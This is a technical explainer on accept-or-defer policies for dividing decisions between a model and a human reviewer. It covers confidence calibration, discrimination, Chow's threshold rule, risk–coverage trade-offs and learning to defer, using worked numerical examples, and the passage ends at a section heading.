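# Accept-or-defer policies: when to act on a model's recommendation and when to leave the decision to a person

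## What an accept-or-defer policy decides

An accept-or-defer policy is a rule for dividing decisions between a model and a person. The model, which might be a classifier that reads medical scans or a language model that checks facts, recommends an answer to each case. The policy determines whether to accept the recommendation and act on it, or to defer and leave the case to the person's judgment. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that content moderation on online platforms commonly works this way, with a model catching posts that plainly break the rules and human moderators taking the ambiguous ones.

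An accept-or-defer policy is useful only because the model and the person make mistakes on different cases. If the model were right whenever the person was, deferring could never improve an answer. It is hard to find the cases where the person would be right and the model wrong, because the right answer isn't known in advance.

Researchers have studied this problem under several names. "Selective prediction" covers models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. "Learning to defer" means training a system to choose between giving its own answer and passing the case to a particular person or group. Researchers who study human-AI teams use the terms "hybridization" or "AI-advised decision making".

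### What goes into the rule, and who applies it

To choose between accepting and deferring, the rule may use the model's confidence, the person's confidence, an explanation that comes with the recommendation, or a combination of these. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is right. A language model can output this number along with its answer, or its designers can sample the answer many times and use the share of samples that agree. People usually pick a point on a scale, which researchers then convert into a probability. An explanation may be a chain of reasons or just the evidence behind the answer.

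A system can apply the rule before any person sees the recommendation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such a policy at Google DeepMind. Their model rated whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The system used the model's rating when the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, and the human raters' verdict otherwise.

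A person can also apply the rule, after seeing what the model recommends. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe a user who sees a recommended label and a confidence, then chooses either to "Accept" the recommendation as the final decision or to "Solve", which means setting it aside and working out the answer alone. The next section derives a confidence threshold from the effort of solving and the penalty for a wrong decision. They assume an idealised user who takes the model's confidence at face value and is equally accurate on every case.

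Who applies the rule limits what the rule can take into account. Before a person has looked at a case, a system can at best predict how confident that person will be. A rule that compares the model's confidence with the person's actual confidence must therefore wait for the person's answer, so it saves no labour. A designer can set an exact threshold in software but has no such control over how a reader weighs a recommendation.

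### Delegation, assistance and combination

Nalisnick and colleagues sort human-AI teams into three basic workflows. In delegation, a routing rule assigns each case to either the model or the person to answer. In assistance, the person always makes the final decision but sees the model's output first, as when a radiologist consults a computer-vision system. In combination, the model and the person both answer, and a formula merges the two answers. One project identified supernovae this way, merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

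Delegation is an accept-or-defer policy that the system applies. Assistance is looser, because a radiologist may let the model shift her opinion a little without adopting or rejecting its answer. Assistance becomes an accept-or-defer policy when her last step is to choose between the model's answer and her own.

Combining the model's and the person's answers falls outside the definition, since it can produce an answer that neither gave. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the example of averaging two numerical predictions. If the model estimates 40 and the person 60, averaging yields 50, whereas an accept-or-defer policy can only return 40 or 60, even if the truth is 50.

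### A worked example

Suppose a model and a person each answer the same 1,000 cases, and the person doesn't see the model's answers. The model's confidence takes only three values. The numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| Model confidence | Cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 510 (85%) |
| 0.80 | 250 | 200 (80%) | 190 (76%) |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 (60%) | 105 (70%) |
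| All | 1,000 | 860 (86.0%) | 805 (80.5%) |

The person is less accurate than the model overall, but her accuracy falls more slowly as the model's confidence drops, and in the last band she is more accurate. A policy that accepts the model's answers in the first two bands and defers to the person in the last band gets 570 + 200 + 105 = 875 cases right, or 87.5%. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it accepts the model's answer, is 85%.

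This policy achieves complementarity, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. The formal definition in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* requires the team's error to be strictly lower than both the person's error and the model's. This is a yes-or-no test, so a margin of 15 cases in 1,000 passes just as a margin of 80 would.

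How much more could a better rule gain? The band table cannot answer that, because it does not show whether the two parties fail on the same cases. A joint table does:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 720 | 140 |
| **Model wrong** | 85 | 55 |

If a policy always chose the correct answer when either the model or the person had one, it would get 720 + 140 + 85 = 945 cases right. This 94.5% is the oracle ceiling. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's accuracy plus the "opportunity", the share of cases where the person is right and the model wrong. The "risk" is the share where the model is right and the person wrong, so deferring would introduce an error. Here the opportunity is 8.5% and the risk 14.0%. Choosing between the two answers can improve on the better party's accuracy by at most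 the smaller of these figures, 8.5 points. Deferring the last band gains 1.5 of those points.

Some of the rest cannot be achieved with that rule. The model is wrong on only 60 cases in the last band, so at least 25 of the 85 cases that only the person gets right must have confidence of 0.80 or above, where the policy accepts the model's answer. Some may not be achievable with any rule, because a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and her lucky guesses count towards the ceiling even though nothing could have predicted them.

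Real joint tables have a similar shape, though with many more cases that both parties get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, with the majority answers of crowd workers on 952 test questions. Both were right on 390, only the model on 266, only the people on 85 and neither on 211. The oracle ceiling was 77.8%, against 68.9% for the model alone. The headroom of 8.9 points is close to that of the invented example, but both parties were wrong on more than a fifth of the questions.

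A joint table also holds only for the conditions under which people answered. If people see the model's recommendation first, their answers change, and so does the table. Shi and colleagues therefore compute opportunity and risk separately for each form of help they give people.

### Calibration and discrimination

A policy that depends on confidence needs that confidence to be informative, which can mean two different things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 0.80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that, in this setting, AUROC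 is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking.

The model in the worked example has perfect calibration and fair discrimination. It is right on exactly 95%, 80% and 60% of the cases in its three bands, and its AUROC is about 0.76 if ties count as half.

If all 1,000 cases instead had a confidence of 0.86, the score would still be calibrated overall, since 86% of the answers are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate the 150 cases worth deferring from the rest, so the policy would have to accept every case or defer every case.

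If we instead relabel the three bands 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.76 and a threshold of 0.975 defers the same 150 cases as before. But the new labels are badly wrong as probabilities, since the model is right in only 60% of the cases labeled 0.97. A person who believed that label, and knew that she gets about seven in ten such cases right herself, would accept all 150 recommendations and get 15 fewer cases right than if she had decided them herself.

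In practice, too, calibration can improve without confidence getting better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, of which 296 were correct. The model's raw confidence averaged 0.973, which is 0.438 above its accuracy. Rescaling brought that gap to −0.003, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, fell slightly from 0.644 to 0.623. Calibration was also only partly fixed, since the gap measured level by level still averaged about 0.16. The overall gap can be near zero despite this because overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others.

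Li and Steyvers (2025) conclude in *Beyond Accuracy* that a developer can often fix calibration (which they call metacognitive calibration) by rescaling the scores, while improving discrimination (metacognitive sensitivity) typically requires changing the model or its training. For an accept-or-defer policy, poor calibration mostly means that the threshold is in the wrong place, but there may be no threshold that works well if discrimination is poor.

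Good calibration and a high AUROC don't guarantee that deferring will produce more correct answers, because both measure only the model. Suppose the person got only 80 of the last 150 cases right. The model's calibration and AUROC would be unchanged, but deferring those cases would lose 10 correct answers instead of gaining 15.

### Overreliance and underreliance

A person applying the policy can err through overreliance, which is following a wrong recommendation, or underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts both with "appropriate reliance", which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. High accuracy alone does not meet that standard. In the worked example, a person who accepts all 1,000 recommendations scores 86.0%, compared with 80.5% on her own, but she follows 140 wrong recommendations,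 including 85 on cases she would have gotten right alone. If she trusts only herself, she gets wrong the 140 cases that only the model gets right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams of people and AI systems answering questions together, defines overreliance more narrowly. It counts only the cases where people who were already right adopted a wrong answer. People did this in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct, and they missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from the AI's correct advice. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show which failure led to more wrong answers.

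Psychologists call the tendencies behind these two failures automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount accurate recommendations because they come from an algorithm, or to avoid the system altogether. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) relates the two failures to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". The 2025 paper's list of possible causes of disuse includes people overestimating their own ability and distrusting a system because of its past errors. A remedy for one failure can easily worsen the other, since a warning that makes people doubt wrong recommendations may make them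 doubt right ones too.

### Why the question matters for overseeing AI

Developers rely on human judgment to catch false or harmful output from AI systems, and they train models partly on human ratings of that output, so a rater's mistake can affect the next model's behaviour. Increasingly, though, people check output that a model judges better than they do on average. In the fact-checking task of Jain and colleagues, the model's ratings were right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervising a more capable system to get harder as the gap widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

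People still catch errors that models miss, so accepting the model's verdict everywhere would be simple but would let some of those errors through. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that oversees other models may share their blind spots and may itself be open to deception. Of the 3,957 safety-related items that Shi and colleagues assembled, committees of three people got 12.7% right that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, and the model got 15.5% right that the committees got wrong.

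The questions that only people get right may also be concentrated in areas that matter for oversight. In the data of Xu and colleagues, tasks about detecting deception made up 19.3% of the test questions but 28 of the 85 (33%) that only the people got right. The count is small and comes from crowd workers paired with one modest model, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. If the pattern holds, a policy that accepts the model's answer wherever the model is better on average would discard human judgment on some of the cases where an overseer most needs it.

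## Accepting when the model's confidence passes a threshold

The simplest accept-or-defer policy accepts the model's recommendation when the model's confidence is at or above a fixed threshold, and defers to a person otherwise. Jain and colleagues tested such a system on fact-checking. Applying the rule requires no human input, so people spend time only on deferred cases. The designer has to decide how to obtain the confidence and where to set the threshold.

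### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. It recommends the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A model that gives a post 0.83 for "harmless", 0.12 for "spam" and 0.05 for "threat" recommends "harmless" with a confidence of 0.83.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of that exact wording. This is a flawed measure of confidence because longer answers automatically get lower probabilities, as Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. The probability of a correct answer is also split among all the ways of wording it. Training a model on human ratings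 may make its token probabilities less well calibrated, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and companies often don't release these probabilities.

Developers can instead prompt the model to give a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. Researchers call this number stated or verbalized confidence. Asking for it takes almost no extra compute and works with any model.

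Agreement among repeated samples, also called self-consistency, relies on some randomness in the model's output. If seven answers out of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. Counting matches is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for free text, where "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words.

Semantic entropy handles free text by grouping the samples by meaning. A second model, built to tell whether one sentence follows from another, puts two samples in the same group if it judges that each implies the other. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, and with each share taken as the fraction of samples in the group, ten samples have an entropy of 0 if they all agree, 0.80 if they split 7, 2 and 1, and 2.30 if they all differ. High entropy means low confidence, so a designer must either accept answers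 whose entropy is below a ceiling or convert the entropy into a probability.

Measuring agreement or semantic entropy multiplies the computation per answer by the number of samples. Neither measure detects a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0.

### Turning a score into a probability

None of these scores is guaranteed to match how often the model is right. A developer can recalibrate a score by collecting cases with known answers that were not used to train the model, then fitting a curve from the raw score to the share of the model's answers that are right.

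Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the raw score and the data determine a and b. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve of any shape that never falls as the score rises. When a higher-scoring group is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges them and gives both their combined accuracy. For example, if 90 of the 100 answers that scored 0.7 were right, but only 80 of the 100 that scored 0.8 were, all 200 would get a confidence of 0.85.

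In the relabeled version of the worked example, the model's three confidence bands are labeled 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, but its accuracy in them is 60%, 80% and 95%. Isotonic regression maps these confidences to exactly 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Platt scaling can only fit a logistic curve, so its values are slightly off, at about 0.58, 0.83 and 0.94. Platt scaling is still often the safer choice when there are few labeled cases, because isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit noise.

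Neither method can move a low-scoring case above a high-scoring one, although isotonic regression can create ties, which is why recalibration doesn't improve discrimination.

### Which signals discriminate best

Stated confidence predicts correctness poorly in small models that answer without extended reasoning. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on four sets of questions. On school maths problems, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it was right 65.1% of the time. The AUROC for stated confidence on these problems was 0.548, barely better than chance, compared with 0.838 for the probability of the answer string. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.700 for stated confidence, 0.793 for agreement among five samples and 0.841 for string probability.

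*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), by contrast, reports tests on two models in which agreement had a higher AUROC and a lower calibration error than either stated confidence or a score based on token probabilities. So it isn't settled whether agreement or token probability works better, but agreement worked better than stated confidence in both papers.

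That result reverses for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared the two signals in three open models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
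| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

One possible reason is that a reasoning model already tries and discards several answers within a single sample, so further samples add less. The last column, which is the most useful for a designer, averages the agreement between two samples with the stated confidence of the samples that gave the chosen answer. This combination beats either signal alone with eight samples. The gains vary by subject, and on law questions even both signals with eight samples reached only 0.681.

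Semantic entropy does well when answers are long or the input isn't text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, methods based on the meaning of repeated samples had the highest AUROC across 12 models, while stated confidence was near chance. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar advantage for models that take audio, but the ranking of methods was less stable on trustworthiness benchmarks.

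Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized open models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to state their confidence in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

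Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst Brier score, 0.367, so a designer can't assume that a newer model states its confidence more reliably. But the benchmark is deliberately unusual. One person wrote all the questions, and a quarter of them are about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination and accuracy, so a designer can't tell from it which of these went wrong.

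### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold that works on familiar cases can fail when the inputs change. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small models to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings. They tested the models on new filings, financial news and general tweets, without adjusting anything in between.

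On filings, the probability of the whole output was the best signal for the main model, with an AUROC of 0.839, but its AUROC fell to 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. A score that used only the tokens of the names had a lower AUROC on filings (0.801) but a higher one on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721). This is probably because the model writes its answer in a fixed format full of brackets and labels, and gives those tokens a probability near 1 whatever the input, which raises the probability of the whole output. On tweets, that probability averaged more than 0.9 even for wrong answers, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted many of them.

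Agreement among five samples was much better calibrated overall, but on both news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the group with the highest agreement. An accept-or-defer policy would accept the answers in that group first, even though they were not the most reliable.

Deferring still helped on filings. When the system accepted only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, the share with an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On news it fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% when the system accepted only a small part of the sentences. On tweets about 95% of sentences had an error, which left too few good ones for any signal to pick out a usefully large set. These were tiny models trained on about 1,000 sentences, so a larger model would probably make fewer errors.

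Recalibration doesn't necessarily carry over to new inputs either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested recalibration methods on data other than the data used to fit them. One version had a low calibration error on familiar questions but did worse than the raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one set of maths problems and tested on another. On new questions, a method can also be better than another at separating right answers from wrong ones but have worse calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a method for training models to give better-calibrated confidence. On a set of factual questions far from the training data, it reports a higher AUROC than a rival method but a larger calibration error.

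### Chow's rule

Suppose for now that the confidence is a true probability. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out where to set the threshold for machines that read printed characters and may reject one that is too smudged to name. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

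Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and d for a deferral. Let p be the highest probability the model assigns to any answer for a case.

1. If the system accepts the top answer, it pays 1 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Any other answer has a lower probability of being right and so a higher expected cost.
2. If the system defers, it pays d.
3. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.
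4. The choice in one case doesn't affect the cost of any other, so making the cheaper choice every time also gives the lowest total cost.

If a deferral is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.80. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. This rule also covers tasks where some errors are worse than others.

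On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system should never defer if the penalty for each deferral is 0.5 or more. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) therefore states Chow's rule for two classes with a threshold of at least one half.

### The price of asking a person

Chow's d is a fixed penalty for deferring a case. When a person decides the deferred case, d has to account for both her chance of being wrong and the time she spends. Suppose she is right with the same probability h on every case and the penalty for her time is c per review. Then d = (1 − h) + c, and the threshold 1 − d becomes h − c.

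The cost c is the cost of one review as a fraction of the cost of one error. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, c is 0.05, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should see every case where the model's confidence is below 0.85. If reviews were free, the threshold would equal the reviewer's accuracy, 0.90.

Bansal and colleagues describe an idealised user who faces the same calculation. Suppose a right decision earns her 1, a wrong one loses her β, and solving a case alone takes effort worth λ. Being right is worth 1 + β more than being wrong, so c is λ / (1 + β) and she should accept when the model's confidence is at least h − λ / (1 + β). A heavier penalty for errors makes her effort count for less by comparison and raises the threshold.

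In the worked example, the model gets 90 of the 150 cases in the 0.60 band right and the person gets 105. Deferring these cases therefore results in 15 fewer errors, or 0.10 per review, so it is worthwhile only if a review is less than 0.10 times as bad as an error. The formula gives the same limit. The person's accuracy in this band is h = 0.70, so the threshold is 0.70 − c, which is above 0.60 only when c is below 0.10.

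Accepting everything results in 140 errors. Deferring the last band leaves 125 errors and adds 150 reviews. If each review counts as 0.05 of an error, the total is 132.5, which is better than accepting everything. At 0.10 the total is 140 and the gain is gone, and at 0.15 it is 147.5, which is worse than accepting everything.

A designer who knew only the person's overall accuracy of 80.5% would set the wrong threshold in this example. With free reviews, the formula would put the threshold at 0.805 and defer the 0.80 band too, where the person gets 190 cases right and the model 200. With reviews at 0.15, it would put the threshold at 0.655 and still defer the last band, although accepting the model's recommendations there would now be better. The person's accuracy varies from case to case, and the next section covers rules that allow for this.

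### Risk and coverage

Often nobody can say how much harm an error would do. The designer can then plot the results of each threshold and choose among them. Researchers who study selective prediction use the risk–coverage curve, which plots coverage against risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the worked example, the curve has three points, and the last column also shows how many answers the model and the person get right in total.

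| Accept at or above | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Risk | Right answers, model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 30 of 600 | 5.0% | 865 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 80 of 850 | 9.4% | 875 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 140 of 1,000 | 14.0% | 860 |

A threshold with a lower risk can give fewer correct answers overall. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 nearly halves the risk, but it sends the person 250 cases that the model handles better. A risk–coverage curve describes only the cases the system decides automatically, so it suits a designer who must guarantee the quality of those decisions but can mislead one who wants the best overall result.

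Each further deferral also removes fewer of the model's errors as the threshold rises. Deferring the 0.60 band removes 60 errors with 150 deferrals, or 0.40 errors per deferral. Deferring the 0.80 band removes another 50 errors but takes 250 deferrals, or 0.20 errors per deferral. This pattern always holds when the probabilities are right, because deferring a case at threshold t removes 1 − t model errors on average.

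Real curves can be much steeper. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways with a model that was right only 34.8% of the time. At a threshold of 0.6, the system accepted only 8% of cases and got 86.4% of those right. At 0.95, it got 98.6% of accepted cases right but accepted only 0.9%, which would leave more than 99% for people to sort.

### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

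Many systems output the probability that the answer is "yes" rather than a confidence in their own answer. A score of 0.03 is then a confident "no", so the rule needs two thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system that answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" at or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a person.

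If both kinds of error are equally bad, accepting when the model's confidence passes a threshold is equivalent to Chow's rule. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so with a threshold of 0.80, a person reviews the cases with scores between 0.20 and 0.80.

Two thresholds are more useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that the correct answer is "yes", and let the loss be A for a wrong "yes", B for a wrong "no" and d for a deferral. An automatic "no" has an expected loss of pB, so it is worth giving when p is at most d / B. An automatic "yes" has an expected loss of (1 − p)A, so it is worth giving when p is at least 1 − d / A. Suppose a bank loses 10 by missing a fraud, 1 by blocking an honest payment and 0.2 by deferring. It should let payments through when the probability of fraud is 0.02 or less, block them when it is 0.80 or more, and send the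 rest to an investigator. If the threshold for "no" is higher than the threshold for "yes", deferring is never the best choice.

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes. The benefit of a review is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that the automatic answer would have been wrong. This is greatest when p is 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so the best cases to review are those with p nearest 0.5.

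That conclusion depends on counting every right decision equally. The utility in their main formula counts only correct "yes" decisions, so it does not penalise false alarms. A designer should use the alternative they mention, which also counts correct "no" decisions. If the target is the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the system finds, the best single cutoff is half the F1 score it achieves. That is never above 0.5, so the cases worth reviewing are no longer centred on 0.5.

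### When reviewers have limited time

A team may have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price per review. Chow's 1957 paper considered this problem as minimizing errors for a given rejection rate. The team can rank cases by how much a review would gain and send those with the largest gains until the reviewers' time runs out. If cases arrive one at a time, the designer can use past data to set a confidence threshold so that the expected number of cases below it matches the reviewers' capacity.

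Hellman and Raviv prove that a system defers at most E / (1 − t) of cases, where E is the model's overall error rate and t is the threshold. This limit helps in planning the reviewers' workload. With an error rate of 14% and a threshold of 0.70, the model is expected to be wrong on 140 of 1,000 cases. Its answer on each deferred case has more than a 30% chance of being wrong, so the system can defer at most 466 cases. The worked example defers only 150. The limit assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. An underconfident model could exceed it and defer more cases than reviewers can handle.

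Muric and Minton ran simulations to find the best result for each level of review capacity. They drew 10,000 scores clustered near 0 and 1, like those of a fairly confident classifier. When reviewers could check 20% of cases, the highest F1 score was about 0.93, and further reviews improved it by less and less. They also applied the method to a system that matches records and estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so this estimate relies on the assumption that the system's probabilities were calibrated.

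The assumption that reviewers are perfect matters as much as calibration does. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would fix 60 errors in the first 150 reviews and 50 more in the next 250. The actual reviewer gains 15 right answers in the first 150 and then loses 10 in the next 250. A team with time to review 400 cases would review them all if it assumed a perfect reviewer, but it would do better to stop after 150.

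### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are correct. Overconfidence does no harm if the model still ranks cases correctly by their chance of being right, because moving the threshold compensates for it. But no threshold can separate two cases with the same stated confidence, even when one is more likely to be right.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show how a single threshold can fail when two classes overlap. In the overlap, their example model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other, so a single threshold accepts too many recommendations of the first class and rejects too many of the second. Moving the threshold in either direction fixes one problem but worsens the other. They propose a separate threshold for each recommended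 class, higher where the model is overconfident and lower where it is underconfident.

Suppose the 250 cases in the 0.80 band of the worked example are yes-or-no questions. The model recommends "yes" in 125 of them and is right in 115 (92%). It recommends "no" in the other 125 and is right in 85 (68%). The band is still perfectly calibrated, since 200 of 250 is 80%. The person gets 95 of each group right (76%). The best policy accepts "yes" and defers "no", which gives 10 more right answers than accepting the whole band and brings the total to 885. A single threshold can't separate the two groups, because every case in the band has a confidence of 0.80. The policy could instead use a threshold of 0.75 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no". Recalibrating "yes" and "no" recommendations separately would work just as well.

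Class-specific thresholds correct only confidence errors that depend on which class the model recommends. If the model were overconfident about short questions and underconfident about long ones, regardless of its answer, separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" would not correct this.

Fumera and colleagues prove that for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds gives at least as much accuracy as Chow's single threshold. This is unsurprising, since the class-specific thresholds can all be set equal. Their algorithm for choosing thresholds starts by rejecting nothing, then repeatedly increases whichever threshold raises accuracy most per extra rejection. They tested it with two classifiers that distinguished five types of field in optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate up to 20%. However,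 they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit the same data better than one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain on new images.

### When a higher threshold stops helping

Raising the confidence threshold is meant to make the accepted answers more accurate, but it can make them less accurate. Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem states that the accuracy of answers at or above the threshold never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which answers are more accurate on average than the answers above that range.

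We can prove this by raising the threshold from a to b, which removes the answers with confidence between a and b. S(a) is a weighted average of S(b) and the accuracy of the removed answers. S(b) is therefore lower than S(a) if the removed answers are more accurate than the rest, and otherwise at least as high.

Raising the threshold can lower accuracy if the model's most confident answers are less accurate than those just below them. Suppose the model in the worked example were right on only 450 of the 600 cases at 0.95, which is 75%. With no threshold, 74.0% of its answers would be right. Accepting only cases at 0.80 or above would raise this to 76.5%, but raising the threshold to 0.95 would lower it to 75.0%. Zheng and colleagues found this kind of drop in accuracy among the most confident answers on news and tweets.

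Doku admits that the theorem is simple and puts more weight on why inversions appear. He distinguishes structural uncertainty, caused by too little data about a case, from contextual uncertainty, caused by changes in the world. His main test used a system that predicts film ratings, with the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For new users, the average error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system withheld up to a quarter of its predictions, starting with the least confident.

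When Doku trained the system on older ratings and tested it on later ones, withholding 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. A long history of ratings doesn't help when someone's taste has changed. Resetting the thresholds on more recent ratings didn't help either, because the score didn't account for changing tastes. Doku got much better results by training five copies of the model from different random starts and using the disagreement between their predictions to measure uncertainty. The error then fell from 1.024 to 1.001 as more predictions were withheld, with only one small reversal.

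These differences are small, and the evidence of failure under change comes mainly from one dataset, but the practical advice is still sound. Before using a threshold, a designer should sort cases with known answers into bands of confidence and check that accuracy rises from each band to the next.

That check needs recent cases, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that systems in use rarely have known answers to test them against. An accept-or-defer policy makes this harder, because people answer only the cases it defers. If the model starts making confident mistakes, nobody will see them unless the designer also sends reviewers a random sample of the cases the policy would have accepted.

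## Learning which cases to hand to a person

A threshold set at a person's average accuracy can defer the wrong cases. In the previous section's worked example, a threshold of 0.805 also defers the 0.80 band, where the model is more accurate than the person, so the policy gets 865 of 1,000 cases right instead of 875.

Using her accuracy in each band would fix this mistake, but her accuracy can also vary within a band. Suppose the person is a nurse and 50 of the 250 cases in the 0.80 band are about medicine. She gets 48 of those right (96%) and 142 of the other 200 (71%), while the model gets 80% of each group right. Deferring the 50 medical cases as well as the 0.60 band would raise the total from 875 to 883. A rule that uses only the model's confidence can't separate the medical cases from the rest, because the confidence is 0.80 in all 250. The system has to predict from the case itself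 how well this person will do on it.

### The optimal rule

Let x be everything the system can observe about a case. Let p(x) be the probability that the most likely answer is right, and h(x) the probability that the person is right, both given x. If every error adds a loss of 1 and reviews add none, the rule follows in three steps.

1. Accepting the most likely answer has an expected cost of 1 − p(x).
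2. Deferring has an expected cost of 1 − h(x).
3. Deferring is therefore better when h(x) > p(x).

Let p(x) be the probability that the model is right on case x, and h(x) the probability that the person is right. If each review costs c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer when h(x) − c > p(x). Chow's rule is the special case where h(x) is constant.

If p(x) is the true probability of the most likely answer given x, then any answer based on x alone is right with probability p(x) at most. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that h(x) can therefore exceed p(x) only if the person knows something that x leaves out, such as a patient's history. Real models fall short of the best possible answer given x, so in practice a person can do better than the model even without extra information.

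### A loss function that teaches a model to defer

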